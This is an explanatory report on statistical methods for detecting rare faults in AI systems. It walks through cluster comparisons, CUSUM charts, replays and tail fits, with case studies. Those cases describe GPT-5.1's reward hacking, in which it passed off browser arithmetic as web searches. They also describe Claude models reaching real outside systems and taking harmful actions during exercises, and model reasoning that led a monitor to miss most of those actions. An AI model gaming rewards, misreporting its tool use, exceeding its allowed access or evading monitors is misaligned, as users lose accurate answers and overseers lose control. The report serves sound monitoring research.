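The faults in these tests were common. They made up 17.3% of the faulty group's calls on Commit0, 3.3% on SWE-bench and 1.1% on ImpossibleBench. The most visible cluster on SWE-bench, the commands that list a project's history, made up 79 of 4,006 calls (2.0%).

If one call in a million is faulty, random review would take about a million calls to find the first case, and a 23-fold reduction would still leave about 43,000. The reduction would probably be much smaller. By a rough calculation, ten faulty calls among 10 million would typically share their region of the map with several thousand ordinary ones, and the excess would be too small to see. Summarizing 10 million calls would also cost about $30,000, based on the SWE-bench comparison, which cost about $35 for 11,855 calls.

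The method is more promising for a fault that is rare overall but concentrated in one place. If one server handles one in 20,000 calls and 2% of its calls are faulty, the overall prevalence is one in a million. But an analyst who compares that server with the others has 10 faulty calls among 500 from it, about the same share as in the SWE-bench cluster.

Clusters can also supply examples for a grader. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a grader's instructions. The examples raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1. For GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger grader, they lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.93, and recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples led the stronger model to apply a narrower definition of cheating. A team should therefore retest a grader after adding examples.

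Other methods have a language model directly describe the differences between two models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an improved version of this approach with one based on sparse autoencoders, networks that pick out interpretable features. The two performed about equally well, and the language model approach usually captured more abstract differences in behaviour.

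### Testing for a surge

A team that already has a rule or a grader for a behaviour can compare counts instead of maps. Suppose a fault normally occurs 10 times a week, and one week it occurs 20 times. If traffic is unchanged and the normal rate really is 10, the Poisson formula gives a 0.35% chance of 20 or more faults, or about 1 in 290.

In practice the analyst has to estimate the normal rate, which weakens the evidence. Suppose the estimate comes from a single earlier week with 10 faults, and the later week has 20. If the rate were constant, at least 20 of the 30 faults would fall in the later week 4.9% of the time. If the estimate instead comes from ten earlier weeks with 100 faults in total, the chance of at least 20 faults in the later week falls to 0.6%.

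The analyst also has to allow for changes in traffic, since twice as many transactions should produce about twice as many faults. Drug regulators have the same problem with side-effect reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) lists several harmless reasons for a surge in reports, including a new product's rapid growth, seasonal use, publicity and duplicate reports. Complaints about an AI system can surge for similar reasons, for example after a screenshot of a strange reply spreads online.

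#### Adding up small excesses

A small but lasting rise may never produce an alarming week. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects such rises by adding up the excess over time. In the version for counts described by Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, the running total on day t is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Yₜ − k)

Here Yₜ is the day's count and k is an allowance subtracted every day. The total cannot fall below zero, so a quiet month does not offset a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. To detect a rise from a normal rate λ₀ to a higher rate λ₁, the standard allowance is

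k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

Suppose an assistant handles a million transactions a day, a fault normally occurs once a day, and the team wants to detect a rise to 3.5 a day. The allowance is then 2.5 / ln 3.5, or about 2. With h set to 3, one week might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

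The alarm goes off on day 7, although no day had more than four faults. A simpler rule that raises an alarm after any day with five or more faults would have missed this rise. On average, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Time to detect 3.5 faults a day | Time to detect 2 faults a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 538 days | 3.2 days | 14 days |
| Five or more faults in a day | 273 days | 3.6 days | 19 days |

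CUSUM is somewhat faster and gives half as many false alarms.

These figures assume that the team knows the normal rate. When Heidema and colleagues simulated charts that used estimated rates without correction, 40% to 60% of the charts gave false alarms more often than intended. More data helped little with rare events. At a normal rate of 0.1 per period, the time between false alarms still had a standard deviation of 44% of its average after 1,000 periods of baseline data. In the example, a fault with a prevalence of one in 10 million would have this rate, and 1,000 periods would take almost three years.

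If the baseline contains no cases, the estimated rate is zero and the uncorrected chart raises an alarm at the first case. Heidema and colleagues propose limits that, even then, keep false alarms to the intended rate with a chosen probability. In their test, a version that used expert knowledge detected nine major outbreaks of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, from records of cases among international travellers, with one false alarm.

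### Comparing counts between groups

Drug safety specialists also need to know which drug a side effect is associated with. As Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, point out, their databases of reports do not reliably show how many people took each drug, so analysts cannot calculate the rate of a side effect. They compare shares of reports instead:

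| | Reports of this side effect | Reports of other side effects |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | A | B |
| All other drugs | C | D |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) and its 95% interval, as given in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, are

ROR = (A/B) / (C/D)

95% interval = e^(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D))

A ratio of 1 means that the side effect makes up the same proportion of reports for this drug as for the others. An AI operator can often improve on this comparison because it knows how many transactions each server or model version handled. It can put transactions without the fault in the right-hand column. For rare faults, the result is then almost exactly the ratio of the two fault rates.

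Suppose one type of server handles 2% of the 10 million transactions but produces 4 of the 10 faults. The odds ratio is

(4 / 199,996) / (6 / 9,799,994) ≈ 33

The 95% interval runs from about 9 to 116, so four occurrences are enough to show that the fault is more common on these servers, but not how much more common.

OpenAI found a similar concentration when it investigated the goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors. Responses with the "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, they mentioned goblins 78 times as often as other responses. This led OpenAI to a training reward for the Nerdy personality that favoured metaphors with creatures. But comparing groups can show where a behaviour is concentrated while missing how far it has spread. A third of the mentions appeared without the setting, and goblins became more common again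 in GPT-5.5, which never offered it.

#### How many comparisons give false signals

*Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS* uses a common drug safety rule that requires at least three reports and an interval with a lower limit above 1.

Suppose a team tracks 20 behaviour types in 50 groups of equal size every week. Each type produces exactly five faults a week, scattered at random, so there are no real clusters to find. A group with only one of the five faults still has an odds ratio of about 12, with a lower limit of 1.4. Without a minimum count, the team would get about 5,000 false signals a year. Requiring at least three faults in a group would reduce this to about four, but a fault seen only once or twice in a group could then never produce a signal.

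The European Medicines Agency's guideline also advises limiting false signals by raising the minimum number of reports rather than the required ratio. Methods that control the false discovery rate can help with long lists of comparisons, but they don't replace judgement. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, which describes a system for finding links between medicines and birth defects, calls expert review the most important step after the statistics.

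Most signals are not confirmed, even after this filtering. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. They closed 74.4% without confirming a concern and passed 2.7% to its safety committee. Most of the rest were still under review or monitoring. Hammad and colleagues describe one false signal that caused concern for some time. An early analysis linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to the nerve disease ALS, but later studies found no increased risk.

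A large problem can also hide a smaller one. Suppose five types of server handle equal traffic. One produces 1,000 faults, another produces 20, and the other three produce 2 each. The type with 20 faults has ten times as many as each of the last three, but it looks good against the average of the other four, which is about 250. Removing the worst type and repeating the comparison would reveal the smaller problem.

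### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic had several of these difficulties at once in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure faults degraded Claude's answers. The table gives the published shares of affected traffic and the comparisons most likely to have exposed each fault:

| Fault | Start | Share of traffic affected | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long ones | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google Cloud | Ordinary requests on the two types of server |
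| Servers gave high probability to unsuitable tokens, including Thai and Chinese characters | August 25 | Not published | Unexpected characters by chip type, before and after August 25 |
| Servers sometimes dropped the most likely token | Late August | Not published | The same calculation by a fast approximate method and an exact one |

Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month. Its tests did not show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. On August 29, a routine change in how the system distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the engineers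 did not immediately connect them to the change.

Comparing the two types of server directly would have made the misrouting much easier to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted answers were poor. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of poor answers would rise from 5% to only 5.04%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the team would have to grade about 4.7 million answers from before the fault and as many from after it. Comparing the servers would take only about 430 answers from each type. Both samples could also come from the same week, so the team would be less likely to mistake a change in users' requests for a change in the system.

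The stray characters were easier to count, since English answers rarely contain Thai. The fault lasted eight days, from August 25 to September 2. If unexpected characters had normally appeared once a day and the fault had raised this to 3.5 a day, the CUSUM chart above would have detected it in about three days on average. A team doesn't need to know in advance to look for Thai, because a program can count every writing system separately for each chip type. This adds comparisons, and therefore false signals, but few writing systems are in common use, so the number stays manageable.

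The dropped token would have been much harder to find by comparing groups of answers. The fault depended on how many requests a server processed together, which operations ran before it, and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so splitting the traffic by server would have mixed good and bad answers in every group. A test program exposed the fault by giving wrong results on Anthropic's specialised chips and correct ones on ordinary processors.

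Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on its live systems. But the three product changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 caused similar confusion, because together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Finding the cause took more than a week, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce.

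Comparing sessions that had been idle for over an hour with other sessions would probably have revealed this bug quickly. But few analysts would think to try that split in advance, and trying every possible split would produce so many false signals that the real one would be hard to find. It is more practical to record which changes applied to each transaction and, after every release, compare the traffic that the change could affect with the rest. The engineers who wrote the session change knew that it applied only after an hour of inactivity, so they could have specified the right comparison before releasing it.

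## Decide whether a rare output belongs to a known tail or has a new cause

Comparing groups takes several cases of a fault, and it is better at showing where they occur than why. An analyst with a single strange output can test it directly. There are four possible diagnoses:

- A rare draw from a common input: the request was ordinary, but the sampling happened to pick unlikely tokens.
- A usual response to a rare input: the model nearly always replies this way, but hardly anyone sends such a request.
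- A changed system or environment: someone retrained the model, a server developed a fault, or a tool gained access it should not have had.
- A new type: the behaviour fits no category in use.

A new type still has a cause, so this diagnosis can apply alongside any of the others. Replays help find the cause, and searching past logs helps show whether the type is new.

### Replay the input

Suppose the analyst sends the same input 1,000 times and 600 of the replies show the behaviour. The input's elicitation probability is then about 60%, with a 95% interval from 57% to 63%, so the behaviour is rare because inputs like this one are rare. If the behaviour's overall prevalence is one in a million, such inputs can make up at most one in 600,000 transactions.

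If none of the 1,000 replays shows the behaviour, the rule of three puts the elicitation probability below 0.3%, so the output was not the model's usual response, at least under the conditions of the replay. But 0.3% is 3,000 times higher than one in a million, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million replays without a repeat.

A few replays are often enough to tell an input that almost never causes a fault from one that often does. Suppose that in 10 million transactions, each ordinary input has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a fault, and ten peculiar inputs each have a 60% chance. On average, the ordinary inputs produce 10 faults and the peculiar ones 6, so a given fault has a 10 in 16 chance of coming from an ordinary input. If five replays of the input don't reproduce the fault, that chance rises to 99%. If even one does, the input is almost certainly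 peculiar.

A lack of repeats can also mean that the replay left out whatever caused the output, such as a faulty server. The logs can sometimes be used to check this. Top-p sampling never picks a token outside the permitted set, so if a trusted copy of the model puts a logged token well outside that set, the reply was not a rare draw and something in the live system went wrong.

Agents are harder to replay because each step may depend on files, websites and earlier tool calls. Giving a replayed agent live tools could also cause the harm being investigated. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools while GPT-5.5 replayed coding sessions from OpenAI's staff. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real continuation with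 a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources. The simulator could also reproduce tool failures from the original session. This matters because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.

A replay should not look like a test, since a model may behave differently if it recognises one. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were real or tests. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all conversations from standard evaluations as tests.

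### Replay it on an earlier version

If the previous version of the model also shows the behaviour in about 600 of 1,000 replays, the tendency is old and only the input is unusual. If the previous version never shows it, a change in the model is the likely cause. Closer results are harder to interpret. If the new version produces nine repeats and the old one three, chance alone would produce an excess at least this large 7% of the time.

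The analyst can separate the model from its surroundings by also replaying the input on a clean copy of the system, with trusted hardware and tools:

| Current model, live system | Current model, clean copy | Earlier model, clean copy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Often | Often | A rare input |
| Often | Often | Never | A change in the model |
| Often | Never | Never | A fault in the servers, tools or other surroundings |
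| Never | Never | Never | A rare draw, or a condition that no replay restored |

A match in overall rates does not prove that nothing changed. Williams and colleagues point out that errors from the replay environment and from a different mix of inputs can partly cancel each other out.

Comparing versions this way is also biased, because the analyst chose the input after the current version failed on it. Two versions with the same overall failure rate may fail on different inputs, and each will look worse on inputs taken from its own failures. To learn which version is worse overall, the analyst should replay a random sample of inputs.

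### Search past logs for the same type

The analyst can write a rule that detects the behaviour and apply it to earlier traffic. A single earlier case would show that the behaviour existed before anyone noticed it. If the search finds none, the analyst can use the number of logs searched and the recall of the search to set an upper limit on how common the behaviour was.

The rule should be neither too narrow nor too broad. "Used a browser to add two numbers and called it a search" might match nothing before a certain date, while "misled the user about a tool" would match thousands of old cases. Searching with both rules shows whether the output is a new version of a known problem.

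### Check whether it exceeds the fitted tail

When an output is extreme on a measurable feature, the analyst can fit a curve to the other outputs and calculate how many outputs that extreme to expect. Suppose one reply among 10 million is 30,000 tokens long, and 1% of the replies exceed 2,000 tokens. With the earlier tail fit (σ = 500) and a shape ξ of 0, the expected number of replies at least that long is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. With a ξ of 0.2, it is 0.37, which gives a 31% chance of at least one. Because the result depends so heavily on ξ, a single extreme value is weak evidence of a new cause unless the analyst knows the shape well.

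A cluster of extreme values is better evidence of a new cause. With a ξ of 0.2, about 32 replies should exceed 12,000 tokens, and usually none would exceed 30,000. If the analyst finds 40 replies above 30,000 tokens and none between 12,000 and 30,000, no generalised Pareto curve with a positive or zero ξ can fit, because such curves always fall as length increases. A loop that continues until it reaches a length limit would produce this pattern. The analyst should fit the curve without the suspect replies, since including them would make the tail look heavier and hide the discrepancy.

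The physicist Didier Sornette calls such extremes "dragon-kings". They lie beyond the tail that the other observations suggest because a different mechanism produced them. Hawkins's definition of an outlier also refers to the suspicion of a different mechanism. One of Sornette's examples is Paris, which is much larger than one would predict from the sizes of other French cities. He argues that dragon-kings can be more predictable than ordinary extremes because the mechanism behind them may leave signs beforehand. For example, an engineer who knows that a model gets stuck in loops can stop a reply after the tenth repetition.

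This test works only for outputs that are extreme on a measured feature. A false claim about a search may have an ordinary length, tone and probability, in which case fitting the tail will not reveal that the claim has a separate cause.

### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

OpenAI found that replaying old conversations with a new model can bring out behaviours that were absent from the original traffic. According to Williams and colleagues, auditing such replays would have revealed calculator hacking, the browser arithmetic that GPT-5.1 presented as web searches, before the model's release. Because the conversations were old and ordinary and the model was new, the replays point fairly clearly to a change in the model as the cause.

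OpenAI classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, meaning that training had reinforced a shortcut that scored well without doing what the developers wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the shortcut let the model avoid citing sources.

Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was also a new type of misaligned behaviour, but it was not rare. It had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This would put it above the 322 per 100,000 turns that GPT-5.4 reached for invented facts, or more than one turn in 310. A team that assumed every unfamiliar behaviour starts out extremely rare would have underestimated its rate by orders of magnitude.

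A replay simulation for GPT-5.4 underestimated the rate of calculator hacking 21-fold, apparently because the replay software differed from the live product. An analyst who relied on the simulation might have called the live cases rare draws from a known tail, although something in the live system made them much more common.

The behaviour could have been included in the categories "reward hacking" and "lying about tools", and tests of GPT-5.1 could have produced examples before its release. GPT-5's logs alone would not have shown how often GPT-5.1 would do this. OpenAI lacked a large enough sample of the new model's replies and an audit that would recognise the behaviour.

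### Claude models that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access open. The incidents consisted of seven runs by four models, including Claude Mythos 5.

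In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September, it revised this diagnosis, concluding that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5, given each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

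The misconfiguration was still a necessary cause, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It created a rare input, an exercise in which the model could reach real targets but was told it could not. Anthropic simulated one such exercise 150 times to find out how Mythos 5 usually responds. The model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

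These percentages probably overstate how often the models would act this way in real use, because another AI system ran the simulation and tried to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also treated the situation as fake in some way, correctly this time. Even so, the result is strong evidence against a one-in-a-million draw. The best diagnosis for Mythos 5 is that a changed environment created a rare input and the model responded to it in its usual way.

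#### When restraint is the rare draw

In another incident, an internal research model stopped after recognising the name of a real company. Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point for up to ten more actions, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. The good outcome was therefore unusual, which nobody could have learned from the original transcript alone.

If every ten further actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the behaviour, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

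Editing the transcript before a replay can show which part of the input matters. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name and other details with obviously fake ones, the share of replays in which the model backed off fell from 5.5% to zero. The share rose to 100% when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. But a neutral opening also raised the share, to 14%, so an analyst needs a neutral edit as a control.

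The starting point of a replay can also affect the result. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets came right before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. In a replay that starts late in a transcript, the model may therefore be influenced by its earlier steps, and a fresh run might go differently.

Anthropic also replayed three of the transcripts on other models. In each case, the model that had produced the transcript was among the least likely to stop, which is expected because the inputs came from its own failures. This bias does not fully explain Mythos 5's result, because the model also did worst in the fresh simulated runs.

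#### Whether the type was new

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

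Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 69 million, but this figure is a poor measure of the risk because few of those transcripts would have combined open internet access with an instruction to break into a target. The rate among those that did must have been far higher.

The case also shows that a model's reasoning can cause a search to miss relevant outputs. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. It is therefore safer to search both with and without the reasoning.

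Anthropic judges that the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before but not a new kind of misalignment. Similar but milder behavior had already appeared in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while doing something reckless, dishonest or destructive. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. Anthropic had not tracked biased reasoning closely before the incidents.

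This only partly supports the tail reading. "Recklessness" is so broad that it could describe almost any harmful action by an agent, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild cases are related to the severe one. The earlier data included a category for the behaviour, but were not enough to estimate well how likely it was in an exercise with real targets. Anthropic also could not find a single root cause in training. METR, which evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

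### The case for irreducible novelty

Both cases look manageable in hindsight, but a defender of irreducible novelty would say that this proves little. A probability is a share of a total, so it requires a list of all possible outcomes. Knight's uncertainty at least came with such a list. When nobody has imagined a behaviour, there is no defined event whose probability could be estimated. Before GPT-5.1, even a statistician with every ChatGPT log could not have called calculator hacking unlikely, because nobody had listed it as a possible behaviour. This problem is hard to see in hindsight, because once a behaviour has a name, it is easy to find an older category that might have included it.

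According to this argument, a longer list would not be enough because the conditions behind the frequencies keep changing. Each release changes the model, and users respond with new kinds of requests. Attackers look for whatever the current monitoring misses, so each improvement to monitoring changes what they do next. Agents that exchange messages create situations that no single agent's log contains. If large systems have causal powers that their parts lack, even complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough to predict what the whole will do.

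These arguments support one another, but some show that the analyst lacks data, while others come closer to showing that no data could help.

#### Outcomes missing from the list

As long as the process is stable, the Good–Turing estimate gives the combined probability of all unseen types without identifying them, but it does not measure their harm. Suppose about 40 of the next million outputs are likely to be of unseen types. If each costs $10, the total cost is $400. If one of them costs $10 million instead, the total is just over $10 million, but the estimate is still 40.

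The argument is therefore right that no one can calculate the expected harm of unseen types from past counts alone. But which types are unseen depends on the sample. A larger sample would include some of them, and people could then study their rates and consequences.

Once a type of rare output has a name, it often turns out to recur. OpenAI counted calculator hacking in two later models, and Anthropic found the January incident after it knew what to look for. It is hard to call a behaviour beyond analysis when it recurs at a rate researchers can measure. But this evidence is biased toward the view that rare outputs belong to a known tail, because researchers write graders and publish rates for behaviours that recur, which leaves out those that happen only once.

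#### Strong and weak emergence

An emergent property, such as the shape of a flock of birds, belongs to a system as a whole but not to its parts. Max Planck Law's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024) distinguishes strong from weak emergence. In strong emergence, the whole exerts causal forces that were not present in the parts. In weak emergence, the parts and their interactions fully account for the property, though it may be surprising.

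The article argues that the predictions of neural networks are weakly emergent. A single artificial neuron cannot predict anything, just as a brick cannot provide shelter, but each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before. Given exactly the same inputs and conditions, the network produces the same result. Random sampling makes a reply harder to predict but adds no new force.

If this is right, strong emergence gives no reason to think that a model's behaviour is unpredictable in principle. Neither of the two cases shows any sign of strong emergence, and changes to training, the input or the surroundings accounted for much of what happened in them.

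Weak emergence is less reassuring in practice, because people may be able to explain a behaviour only after seeing it. In grokking, for example, a small network can answer all its training problems correctly after 1,000 steps of training while failing on nearly all new ones. Around step 100,000 its accuracy on new problems suddenly starts to rise, and by step 1 million it is almost perfect. Someone who extrapolated from the first 10,000 steps would have missed this because they lacked data about the later network, which testing it again at step 1 million would have provided.

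#### Black swans

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Taleb describes events that lie outside normal expectations, have an extreme impact, and seem explainable afterwards. He gives the example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal adds to the evidence that humans are kind, and it is strongest just before the turkey is killed for Thanksgiving.

After 1,000 safe days, the rule of three would put the turkey's daily risk below 0.3%, but only by assuming that every day carries the same risk, which the butcher knows is wrong. Taleb stresses that a black swan depends on the observer, and in this example the turkey lacks information that the butcher has. An operator who studies only an AI system's past outputs is in the turkey's position. An operator who also knows which model, tool or permission will change next week is closer to the butcher's.

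Taleb's other main point, which is harder to answer, is that when a tail is heavy, one event can do more damage than all the earlier ones combined, and a long record without such an event does not show that the tail is thin. The same problem arose with the 30,000-token reply, which a small difference in ξ made either impossible or unremarkable. More data would narrow the range of estimates, but a disaster expected once in a billion transactions may happen before the analyst has enough. This is a reason to limit the damage any single output can do, whatever its estimated probability, for instance by restricting an agent's permissions.

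Sornette's dragon-kings lead to different advice because a separate mechanism causes them, and that mechanism can sometimes be found and monitored. One example is open internet access in an exercise that was supposed to be isolated. A routine connection test before each exercise might have found the open connection, without any estimate of how a model would behave.

#### Interacting agents and adaptive users

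It helps to write the prevalence of a behaviour as a sum over all possible inputs x:

prevalence = Σ f(x) × p(x)

Here f(x) is how often people or programs send the input, which depends on everyone who uses the system and can be measured from logs. The input's elicitation probability, p(x), depends on the model and its surroundings and can be measured by replaying the input.

The number of possible inputs grows enormously when agents interact. A thousand agents can form about 8 trillion different groups of five, and each group can exchange messages in countless ways. An analyst can still treat a whole exchange as one transaction, simulate many of them and count what happens. The obstacle is missing data, which will be permanent for most combinations because no operator will sample more than a tiny share of them. The Claude incidents are not evidence either way, because each run involved a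 single model working alone.

Adaptive users are a more fundamental problem. An attacker who learns that one wording fails will try another, so f(x) depends partly on what the defender does. Suppose an input makes a model produce dangerous instructions 60% of the time, but nobody has ever sent it. It adds nothing to the prevalence until someone posts it online, and a day later it may be the most common attack. Even unlimited old traffic would not have given a reliable forecast, because past frequencies do not determine which inputs attackers choose.

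This is close to novelty in principle, but it concerns how often the input arrives, not what the model does with it. The defender can still search for inputs with a high p(x) without knowing f(x), and fix them before anyone else finds them.

#### New abilities

Replaying old conversations uses the old f(x) in place of the new one. This worked reasonably well across the GPT-5 series, where people used each model much like the last. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They say that if new abilities bring risks that old inputs do not elicit, even sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling would not be enough.

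Suppose a new version of an assistant can make phone calls. No earlier user asked for a call because the assistant could not make one, so f(x) in the formula is zero for all such requests in the old traffic. Replaying a billion old conversations would still give zero. Importance sampling would not help either, because it can increase the weight of rare inputs but not of inputs absent from the data.

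Before release, the developers can write their own requests for phone calls and measure p(x) for each. This would catch many faults, but the requests would reflect the developers' guesses about what people will want. Nobody can estimate the prevalence of a fault in phone calls from past use until people start using the feature. If the developers first offer it to a small group and check 10,000 calls without finding a fault, the rule of three applies again, and the prevalence among similar users is probably below 3 in 10,000.
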